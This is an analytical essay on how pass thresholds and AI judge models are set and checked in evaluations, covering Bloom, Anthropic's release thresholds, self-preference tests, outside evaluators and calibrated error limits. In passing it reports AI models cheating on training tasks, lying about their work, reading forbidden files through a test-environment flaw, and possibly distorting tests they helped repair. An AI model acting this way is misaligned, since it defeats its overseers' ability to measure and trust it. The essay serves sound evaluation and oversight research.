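*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for pass criteria that change. Its system improves agents and evaluators together, but keeps the evaluator fixed for a set period. After that, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on a separate, fixed set of examples with known verdicts. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so agents can't keep credit earned under an easier standard.

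On DeepSWE, a set of difficult programming tasks, this search produced a coding agent that passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search without the evolving code reviewer. This is fairly strong evidence because the agents were scored with the benchmark's own tests, which they couldn't change.

The results for writing scientific papers are harder to interpret. A reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, until the acceptance rates were similar. But equal rates are the right standard only if the AI and human papers are equally good, and no human reviewer read the AI papers.

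The best writing agent from this search had 40.5% of its papers accepted, versus 21.8% for the comparison agent. Four AI reviewers made those decisions, and one of them came from the same search as the best writing agent. Without that reviewer, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so its decisions don't explain the gain. The other three reviewers could still favor papers with the same faults, and people would have to read the papers to find out.

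## Safety tests run by AI and the thresholds for release

AI developers also use judge models to look for dangerous behaviour in new models before release. A false pass here can do far more harm than accepting a weak scientific paper. In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a free tool that automates most of this testing. A researcher names a behaviour, and AI models write the scenarios, act them out with the model under test and score what it does. People choose the score at which a conversation counts as showing the behaviour.

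### How Bloom measures a behaviour

Bloom tests a model in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). First, a model reads the researcher's description of a behaviour and any example conversations, then writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it comes about. It then invents detailed scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. An agent acts out each scenario, playing both the user and any software tools, and adapts to the tested model's replies. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

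The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. A high score is bad, so a conversation passes if it scores below 7. Gupta and colleagues measured the rate for 16 models and four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage when instructed. For each model and behaviour, they ran three sets of 100 conversations, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator.

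People choose the behaviour and the cut-off, but models help to set the criteria. In the first stage, a model writes a description of the behaviour that acts as a rubric for later stages, and the same model can also do the judging. If a researcher asks about flattery and the model's description covers only praise for bad writing, the test could miss a chatbot that agrees with a user's false medical beliefs. To catch such misreadings, the researcher is supposed to generate a few sample conversations, check that they capture the intended behaviour and adjust the settings before running the full test.

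The cut-off can matter as much as the criteria. In this invented example, Bloom runs 100 conversations with each of two models.

| | Scores 1–5 | Score 6 | Score 7 | Scores 8–10 | Rate with cut-off 7 | Rate with cut-off 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 14% | 16% |
| Model B | 72 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 10% | 28% |

Model B looks safer with a cut-off of 7, but lowering the cut-off to 6 nearly triples its rate and makes Model A look safer, though neither model's behaviour has changed. Model A has a greater number of serious cases, while Model B has a greater number of borderline ones. Which is worse depends on the behaviour, since a borderline case of flattery may not matter much but a borderline attempt at sabotage probably does.

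Bloom can also report the average score, which needs no cut-off. But a model that often misbehaves slightly can have the same average as one that misbehaves severely but rarely. Publishing the number of conversations at each score would be more useful for a release decision, because readers could then apply a different cut-off.

### Checking the judge against people

How harshly the judge scores affects these rates as much as the cut-off does, so Gupta and colleagues compared judge models' scores with people's. They scored 40 conversations covering 12 behaviours by hand and had 11 judge models score the same ones. Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at .86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at .75.

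The higher figure is based on only 40 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly .74 to .93. Each behaviour had only three or four conversations on average, too few to show whether the judge is reliable for any one behaviour. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes these two models made, which they think partly explains why the two did best.

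A rank correlation also shows almost nothing about how severely a judge scores, as with the essay graders. The researchers made a more useful comparison by sorting the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most often on the low and high groups, so people tend to agree when the judge counts a conversation as a case of the behaviour. The judge and the human scorers agreed less on the medium group, which ends just below the cut-off. If people would have given a 7 to half of Model B's 18 conversations with a score of 6, its true rate would be 19%, not 10%.

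Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on ten odd behaviours they had planted in models through hidden instructions. They ran 50 conversations with each instructed model and 50 with its ordinary version. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers read those conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers knew which models had the instructions. But a planted behaviour is probably more obvious than one that arises by accident, so the test doesn't show how well Bloom handles cases near the cut-off.

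A low rate can also mean that the tester was weak. In one test, a model had instructions to become peppier over the course of a conversation. It scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about 6 points higher when other models ran them, with the same cut-off and judge. Anyone who sets a maximum rate for release therefore also has to fix which model runs the conversations, or a developer could meet the limit by choosing a weaker tester.

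Chance also affects the scores. When the researchers ran each scenario five times, the scores varied most for scenarios with averages near the middle of the range. Such a scenario may score above 7 in one run and below it in the next. Running more conversations makes the overall rate steadier, but it doesn't show whether 7 was the right cut-off.

### When a model reaches its preset thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, ties stricter safeguards to defined levels of capability. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of these levels was AI R&D-4, the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company couldn't easily test for that directly, so it set thresholds in advance on shorter benchmark tasks. A model that scored well below them clearly couldn't do the job,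 but one that reached them still might not be able to, because research takes much longer and requires more judgement than the tasks did.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model roughly reached these thresholds. Anthropic then ruled out AI R&D-4 based mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees. None believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with current or near-future tools.

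People, not the model, changed what evidence the company would accept that a model fell short of the AI R&D-4 threshold. They kept the threshold's definition. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, another internal team criticised it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision.

Anthropic argues that the definition sets a very high bar, which short tasks can't represent, and that the company already relies on expert judgement for other risks. It also prepared for the possibility that the ruling was wrong. AI R&D-4 requires a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised to write a report to that standard for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous model, so that compliance wouldn't depend on such a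 subjective ruling.

This reduced the harm a false pass could do, but Anthropic planned to publish the report only after launch, so outsiders couldn't use it to object before release. The argument about short tasks is also right, though limited. A test designed only to rule out a danger is of little further use once a model scores well on it.

However, the replacement evidence was weak. Even if the 16 employees were a random sample, a result of none out of 16 is compatible with up to 17% of staff holding the opposite view. All 16 worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and the independence rules for financial auditors are meant to prevent this kind of conflict of interest. The answer also depended on which tools the model was assumed to have. Some respondents thought Opus 4.6 might already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful tools, and on one automated test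 an experimental set-up more than doubled the standard set-up's performance.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the system cards of major AI models, argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and wouldn't reliably give the right answer for a later one. Nine months later, Mowshowitz raised a more specific objection in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of Anthropic's next generation of models, asking what biology test result would have been high enough to trigger the next threshold.

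In one test, specialist teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult projects in 16 hours. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought they couldn't have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made pervasive errors of judgement.

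Mowshowitz agreed that these results didn't warrant the stricter biology threshold, but objected that each new model does a little better and the company then decides whether the improvement is enough. If Anthropic had committed beforehand to treat, say, a feasibility score of 6 as crossing the threshold, critics could have argued about the number before a product's release depended on it. A fixed number might still be wrong, but the company would then have to explain publicly why it was changing it.

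Opus 4.6 had some influence over its own tests. Anthropic's staff used it extensively to debug the software that ran the tests, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could use such work to distort the measurements. The company considered this risk small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals of that kind.

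That reasoning is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from tests the model had helped repair. Innocent mistakes can also do damage. In the code-rating case described earlier, a broken rubric made every score a 3, and the system chose it as an improvement. Anthropic warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It would be sensible for people, or at least a different model, to review any change that affects how a test computes its score. Rerunning old models on the changed test would also show whether their scores move.

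### A high score classed as inconclusive

A different problem arose in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic has two levels for the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. A model reaches Tier 2, the higher level, if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

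Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test on simulated social media. The model had to run a campaign for several weeks, opening accounts, posting messages and coping with bans. The campaign's aim was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions of its models, trained with less emphasis on refusing harmful requests, to see what they could do. The scores below, out of 32, are medians of eight attempts at the hardest level.

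| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. And Claude simulated the campaign's targets, so the test couldn't show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their new beliefs.

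The second reason is stronger because Tier 2 is partly defined by effects on people. But Anthropic's staff could have seen this limitation before they ran the test. If simulated targets can never establish that a model has reached Tier 2, it isn't clear what the test's Tier 2 range was for. The first reason isn't very reassuring either. A test with a low ceiling can't show how far a model is above a threshold, but a model above the threshold would score near the ceiling.

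After an inconclusive result, the company must still decide how to treat the model, and the formula from the first section gives one way to decide. Let p be the probability that the model is below Tier 2. If wrongly treating the model as below Tier 2 is nine times as bad as applying unnecessary safeguards, the company should treat it as below only when p is at least 0.9. That much confidence would be hard to justify after a score of 29.5 out of 32. If the two errors were equally bad, a probability of 0.5 would be enough. We can't tell from the label "inconclusive" which ratio the company had in mind.

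The practical harm may be limited. The fully trained versions refused to take part in either scenario, and Anthropic is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test. It could also decide now what to do if a model reaches the ceiling of that test, such as treating the model as over the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise. This would sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, but would give the company a reason to build the harder test quickly.

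### Claude models as judges of Claude models

Anthropic often uses one Claude model to judge another. For its main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, it ran about 4,100 sessions in which one model probed the tested model and a separate judge scored the result on several dozen qualities. People wrote most of the scenario descriptions, unlike in Bloom. In other tests, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for cheating during training and found that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in about 0.06% of episodes in one large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

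These rates also depend on how strict the judge is. Anthropic built one classifier to flag only clear-cut cases of models lying about their own work. It flagged Mythos 5.1 in 0.18% of episodes on a shared set of tasks. This strict standard reduces false alarms but is bound to miss some lies, so the rate is better for comparing models than for estimating how often they lie.

If Claude judges went easy on other Claude models, all such results would look too good. To measure this, Anthropic has a model grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user. The model grades each transcript twice, once labelled as Claude's work and once as the work of another company's model. Only the label changes, so it must account for any consistent difference between the scores.

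Anthropic ran a self-preference test of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that model's system card, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points out of 10 for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between. Anthropic repeated the test on Mythos 5.1 and found a bias of 0.1 points, which it describes as the first clear case since Opus 4.7.

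A bias of this size would rarely change a verdict. Suppose a Bloom judge gave whole-number scores and the bias took one point off a random tenth of the conversations. In the invented example above, six of Model A's conversations scored exactly 7. On average, 0.6 of them would drop below the cut-off, lowering the model's rate from 14% to 13.4%. Moving the cut-off by one point had a larger effect on both models.

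But the test measures only the effect of the label. A judge may also favour Claude's writing without a label, as in Pombal and colleagues' tests, or share the blind spots that produced the bad behaviour. Either problem would affect both scores equally, so it would cancel out when Anthropic subtracts one from the other. A stronger check would compare the scores Claude gives with those human graders give, on transcripts from Claude and from other companies' models.

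Mythos 5.1's training revealed another weakness of checks by models. Anthropic had used older models to look for ways to cheat in its computer-use training tasks, but those models weren't capable enough to find them all. After staff noticed that some tasks rewarded models for guessing passwords, a full audit found that about half of the training environments either encouraged cheating or made it possible. A check that depends on a model's failure to find a loophole needs repeating whenever a more capable model becomes available.

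Anthropic has also begun to publish what it calls "Claude's review of this assessment". For the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic gave the earlier Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the section on alignment (whether the model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions) and access to many of the company's internal discussions. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns.

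Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate and candid but questioned Anthropic's choice of what to include. For example, the draft described one case of a model getting round the limits of a test environment, but included only in aggregate two others that staff had internally grouped with it. Mythos 5 also thought the list of the audit's blind spots omitted some that staff had discussed. Anthropic replied in print that it needed outside partners' permission to describe the other two cases, which it considered less worrying. It regarded the missing blind spots as an unavoidable limit of behavioural tests.

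The review set no threshold and could not block the release. As with GPT-6-Astra and the physics answer key, the model could only raise objections for people to consider. Readers learned from it about two incidents they might otherwise have missed. A favourable review is less informative, since the reviewer came from the same company and model family, and Anthropic chose the reviewer's question and sources.

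### What outside evaluators can decide

AI companies have good reason to involve outsiders. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed. One partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in a test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to see. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same.

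An evaluator's access limits what it can find, and how much of that the public learns depends on who controls the report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. It had access through Anthropic's programming interface and received some information from the company. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

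Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access closer to that of its staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. For a broader picture, METR recommends its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic over the Mythos 5.2 summary, because it had much more internal information for the later assessment.

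In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Four evaluators are more likely than one to notice a problem, unless it is outside all of their scopes. A delay could matter more than a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime. Because METR works with both companies, any blind spot in its methods could affect both.

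At Anthropic, outside evaluators contribute evidence, but the company decides whether to launch. Mowshowitz reports that METR's later assessment put the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic nevertheless ruled that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second threshold for autonomy, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Better access for evaluators can make the estimate more precise, but someone still has to decide how large a speed-up should count as crossing the threshold, preferably before seeing the estimate.

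### A legal duty to set thresholds first

Article 9(8) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires testing of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market or into use. The tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. High-risk uses include marking students' work and screening job applicants. General-purpose models such as Claude come under separate rules.

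The article requires a threshold that is fixed before testing and suits the purpose, but it does not specify whether a person or a model should choose it. A provider could therefore let a judge model suggest the pass mark. Making the mark suit the purpose is harder than fixing it in advance. A company that sold an essay grader could set a mark of 600 before testing without knowing that its judge scored essays 148 points too low. A probabilistic threshold, such as a limit of 5% on the share of good essays that fail, would require the company to measure the judge's errors against a trusted set of human scores.

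## Thresholds computed from human labels and an error limit

Once a company has measured its judge's errors, software can compute a threshold from human labels and an error limit. This is the best argument for letting software set the threshold, because people still choose the limit and can check the labels.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents an early version of this method for judges that pick the better of two responses. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies the method to judging whether a factual answer is correct, and adds a web search for doubtful cases.

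### From an error limit to a threshold

The judge reads a question and an answer, without a reference answer, and replies True or False. When asked which North African country's flag is plain green, the model under test answered Chad. The judge passed this answer from memory but failed it after a web search turned up Libya's old green flag.

The procedure starts by measuring the judge's uncertainty. When the judge is about to write its verdict, it gives some probability p to True and the rest to False. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the two:

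U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

U is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.50 when p is 0.8 and to 0.06 when p is 0.99. It is also 0.06 when p is 0.01, because the judge then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer being wrong.

The judge then marks every answer in the calibration set, a collection of answers with trusted labels that the researchers keep apart from the final test. For each possible threshold, the software counts the accepted verdicts, those with an uncertainty at or below the threshold, and how many of them the labels contradict.

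Suppose a threshold accepts 208 verdicts and 5 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2.4%, but another 208 verdicts might include more errors. The software therefore calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the true error rate at which 5 or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time. For this threshold, the bound is just under 5%. A threshold qualifies if its bound is no higher than the error limit, and the software picks the qualifying threshold that accepts the most verdicts.

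If the first verdict is too uncertain, the software searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. The second verdict has its own threshold, and the software chooses the two thresholds as a pair. If the second verdict is also too uncertain, the judge abstains and the answer should go to a person.

Let α be the error limit, 1 − δ the confidence level, and R the true share of wrong verdicts among those accepted. For a pair of thresholds that passes the test, the procedure aims to guarantee that

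Pr(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The researchers set δ at 0.05. With an error limit of 10%, if many teams each drew their own calibration set and followed the procedure, at least 95% would get thresholds at which no more than 10% of accepted verdicts were wrong. Like calibration, the guarantee applies to groups of verdicts, not single ones, and it doesn't cover answers on which the judge abstains.

The limit also counts false passes and false fails together. Suppose the judge gives accepted verdicts on 800 good answers and 200 bad ones, and 100 of those 1,000 verdicts are wrong. That meets a 10% limit even if all 100 errors are false passes, which would mean half the bad answers pass. A team that considers one error much worse than the other needs a separate limit for each.

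### Error rates and coverage

The researchers drew 2,000 questions from each of four public sets of factual questions. Two models answered them, and four small judge models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, graded the answers. In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers used a random half of the questions for calibration and the other half for testing. In all 32 combinations of question set, answering model and judge, the average error rate stayed at or below every limit they tried, from 5% to 25%.

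Coverage, the share of answers that receive an accepted verdict, varied widely. The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B, which both wrote and judged the answers. The last column includes a correction for trying many thresholds.

| Question set | Error limit (%) | Wrong among accepted (%) | Coverage (%) | Coverage with correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 8 | 63 | 1 |
| PopQA | 10 | 9 | 87 | 0 |
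| HotpotQA | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 20 | 16 | 100 | 93 |
| PopQA | 20 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 20 | 18 | 74 | 30 |
| Natural Questions | 20 | 18 | 82 | 5 |

The judge with search results reached full coverage on PopQA at a 20% limit because it was wrong only 12% of the time even without a threshold. HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, is more typical of what a team would face. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would grade about 740, getting about 130 of them wrong, and leave 260 for people to mark. At a 5% limit, this judge covered 12% of TriviaQA and almost none of the other three sets.

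The pass criterion also covers what happens to those leftover answers. The researchers excluded them from the results. If a company let them pass by default to save money, it would have no guarantee for the answers the judge was least certain about.

The researchers give web search a little too much credit for the improvement. On HotpotQA, at the 20% error limit, coverage was 5% without a second attempt and 74% with a second attempt that used search. They write that the versions without search reached at most 7%, but their results include one that reached 57%. That version used the same second prompt, with the space for search results left empty. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from the new prompt, and only the last 17 points from the search results.

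People should fix the error limit before they see the coverage. On HotpotQA, raising the limit from 10% to 20% increases coverage from 4% to 74%. A team that hoped to automate its marking would be very tempted, after seeing those figures, to accept a 20% limit that it might otherwise have rejected.

### How many labels a limit needs

The smallest possible calibration set follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is R, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted verdicts is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

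R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 correct verdicts in a row, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 13.9%. It first falls below 5% at 59 verdicts and below 1% at 299. The number of consecutive correct verdicts the team needs is roughly 3 divided by the error limit.

Each error raises the number of accepted verdicts a team needs. To stay within a 5% limit, the team needs 93 if one is wrong and 124 if two are. For a 1% limit, a single error raises the number from 299 to 473.

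The figures of 59 and 299 count only accepted verdicts, so a team needs more labelled answers than that. If a threshold accepts one verdict in ten, it takes about 590 labelled answers to get 59 accepted verdicts, and nearly 3,000 to get 299. More labels also improve coverage, though by less and less. On HotpotQA at the 20% error limit, coverage was 55% with 200 labelled answers, 70% with 500, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500.

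One could skip the upper bound and choose the threshold whose observed error rate is just within the limit. Jung and colleagues tested this with real human preferences and 500 calibration examples. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits. On pairs of chatbot replies, with a target of 85%, it did so in 54.4%. Success in about half the splits is expected, because a threshold at the edge of the limit is roughly as likely to be too loose as too strict.

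Jung and colleagues' full method uses the upper bound and starts with a cheap judge, passing doubtful cases to stronger ones. It met the targets in 90.8% and 91.0% of splits, in line with the 90% confidence level they chose. Its coverage was 55.7% and 63.2%, about the same as GPT-4's without the bound.

They also took GPT-4's confidence at face value, so that a target of 90% meant accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9. This is the closest their experiments come to a judge that sets its own threshold. The method met the target in 42% of splits for the summaries and 0.1% for the chatbot replies. The models' confidence was still useful for ranking verdicts, but human labels were needed to find out how reliable the verdicts at a given confidence level were.

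### Trying many thresholds on the same labels

Each upper bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. That is tolerable for one threshold, but the software in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tries many and keeps the most lenient one that passes. If 20 thresholds all had error rates slightly above the limit, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

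The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of attempts. With 1,000 calibration answers, each of the two thresholds can take up to 1,000 values, which gives up to a million pairs. For a million pairs, the chance allowed for each falls from 0.05 to 0.00000005. Meeting a 5% error limit then requires 328 error-free verdicts instead of 59.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* leaves this correction out of its main results, although only the corrected version has the full guarantee for the pair that the software selects. The correction makes little difference when the questions are easy and the limit is loose. But on Natural Questions with a 20% limit, it reduces coverage from 82% to 5%, and with a 10% limit, coverage falls to nearly zero on all four datasets.

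The researchers reply that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same verdicts, so a million pairs don't amount to a million independent attempts. They are probably right that a much smaller correction would be enough. They also point out that the error rates stayed within the limits without the correction, but those rates are averages over 100 splits, and the guarantee applies to each split. Where the average was 18% and the standard deviation 1 to 2 points, between 2% and 16% of the splits would be above 20% if the error rates were normally distributed. Some of that spread is chance variation in the test half, so this doesn't prove that the uncorrected thresholds fail too often, but the averages can't rule it out.

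A team can avoid most of the extra labeling by trying fewer thresholds. If it lists 20 threshold pairs before looking at the labels, it needs 117 error-free verdicts for a 5% error limit.

Jung and colleagues avoid the correction with fixed-sequence testing. They test the thresholds one by one from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. The list has to start at a threshold that accepts a fair number of verdicts, because the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 95% after one correct verdict.

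Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that this relies on errors becoming steadily rarer as confidence rises. With GPT-4 as the judge, they found that more confident verdicts did not always agree with people more often. The guarantee still holds, because every threshold must pass its own test, but a cluster of confident errors near the start of the list can end the search early and leave many good verdicts unused. Jin and colleagues therefore train a small network to rank verdicts that people agree with above those they disagree with. They report that this meets the target more often, though training the network also requires human labels.

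### Hindsight and held-out tests

Many developers set no error limit and choose the threshold that gives the best results on their labelled examples. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, show how much this can overstate a system's performance. They studied Jev, a cheap model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. Jev's verdict stands if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise a more expensive language model decides. They compared this combination with the most accurate single judge on nine sets of human-marked work.

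The threshold was chosen in two ways. The hindsight threshold is the one that performed best on the same cases used to score it. The held-out threshold was chosen on a random half of the work and scored on the other half, and the results were averaged over 50 splits. The table shows the accuracy of the combination minus that of the best single judge.

| Work judged | Hindsight (points) | Held-out (points) |
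|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Topical conversation (USR-TC) | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | −5.2 | −7.3 |

With hindsight, the combination beat the best single judge on five of the nine sets, but on held-out work it did so on only three. The two methods differed by only 0.8 points on average, but the largest gain available was 2 points, so hindsight was enough to make two small losses look like successes. The threshold does not account for all of the difference, because each half in the held-out test also selected its own expensive judge and best single judge, using half as much data. Developers usually make those choices with hindsight too, so the comparison is still a fair warning.

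A threshold is also of little use if the judge's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. On essays by people learning English, a randomly chosen correct verdict from Jev had a 49% chance of being more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, about the same as a coin toss. With a strict error limit, the procedure in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* would find no acceptable threshold for these essays and would leave them to people.

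### Doing without human labels

Human labels are the expensive part, and some methods avoid them. Sarmah and colleagues list one option that calculates a threshold from the scores alone, as the average score plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is their number. The "95% confidence" attached to this threshold refers to uncertainty about the average score and is unrelated to how many verdicts are wrong. As n grows, the threshold approaches the average. Sarmah and colleagues note that checking such a threshold still requires labels.

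Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use agreement among judges instead. Their method filters criteria, not verdicts. Several judge models apply each criterion to a number of outputs, and the software estimates how consistently they can apply it:

consistency = (1 + outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + all outputs)

If the judges agree on 9 outputs out of 10 for one criterion, the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. If they agree on 8 for another, it is 9/12, or 0.75. A cut-off of 0.80 keeps the first criterion and drops the second. The judges then decide by majority vote whether each output meets the remaining criteria.

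On JudgmentBench, a collection of legal work with human marks, this filter raised the judges' agreement with people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, a substantial gain for a step that uses no human labels. But Chen and colleagues tried five cut-offs on these marks, and the 0.743 comes from the strictest, which did best, so it partly reflects hindsight. Kappa also rose partly because the filter removed criteria that are hard to apply.

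On two sets of financial tasks, the gains were smaller but kappa ended up higher, rising from 0.851 to 0.971 on one of them. The reference for these tasks was another language model's verdicts, and only 286 of 624 criteria were kept. The consistency estimate predicted agreement with that reference fairly well, with correlations of .59 and .56, compared with .13 for agreement with people's marks on the legal work.

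Like the reliability figures in the exam study, the filter can't detect an error that the judges share. On the legal work, people marked criteria as met 47.1% of the time, while the judges did so 55.6% to 62.9% of the time. So in every 1,000 checks, the judges gave at least 85 to 158 passes that people would have refused. The method also needs at least three judges, and it didn't help on two sets of tasks that had only two judges.

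A second stage of CalibratedRubric picks the criteria that best separate good systems from weak ones. For one kind of financial task, 49 selected criteria matched the full ranking of systems as closely as 131 random ones, so there is much less to mark. Selecting criteria this way works for rankings but can damage a pass criterion. A requirement that every current system meets can't affect the ranking, so the software gives it no weight. But a company would still want the next system to fail if it broke a requirement such as keeping client data confidential.

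### When the guarantee stops holding

All these calculations assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set, though small departures may do no harm. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches three months later for two question sets. Fewer than half of the top results were the same, yet the average error rates stayed within the limits. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on chatbot replies from one group of models and tested them on replies from another, and still met the target in over 90% of splits.

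Changing the answering model or the judge matters more. When Qwen3-8B judged its own PopQA answers under a 15% error limit, the thresholds accepted all of its verdicts, and 12% were wrong. When the larger Llama 3.1 70B answered the questions, the same judge was wrong 23% of the time even with search results, so keeping the same thresholds would probably push errors over the limit. The researchers recommend recalibrating after any change to the task, the answering model or the judge. That includes a new version of the judge, since versions can differ by more than 100 points on the same essays.

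Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a method that requires less labeling than recalibrating a judge for every new system. They use labels for one system's responses to convert the judge's scores into estimates of quality. For each new system, they label a small sample and test whether the estimates are right on average. If not, they recalibrate or decline to report a figure. In a trial on nearly 5,000 prompts, the estimates passed this test for three variants of a chatbot but were 0.31 too high for one instructed to be unhelpful. That is a large error, given that their example of a system's value is 0.72. The labels in this trial came from GPT-5, so the trial shows that the check can detect departures from GPT-5's judgments, which may differ from people's.

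Wrong labels are harder to notice because the procedure treats them as the truth. A judge's verdict can be wrong only if it contradicts a correct label or if the label itself is wrong, so

true error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the labels + error rate of the labels

If the judge disagrees with 5% of the labels and 4% of the labels are wrong, up to 9% of its verdicts may be wrong. The method in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* is designed to use human labels, but in the main experiments a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers. For the results in the table above, Qwen models therefore wrote, judged and labelled the answers. Comparing an answer with a reference is fairly easy, but these models may well make some of the same mistakes as each other.

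Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges share errors even when they come from different companies. They checked how three other language models had judged 84 of the cases that Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. A model that labels a calibration set is therefore likely to approve the same errors that a confidence threshold lets through.

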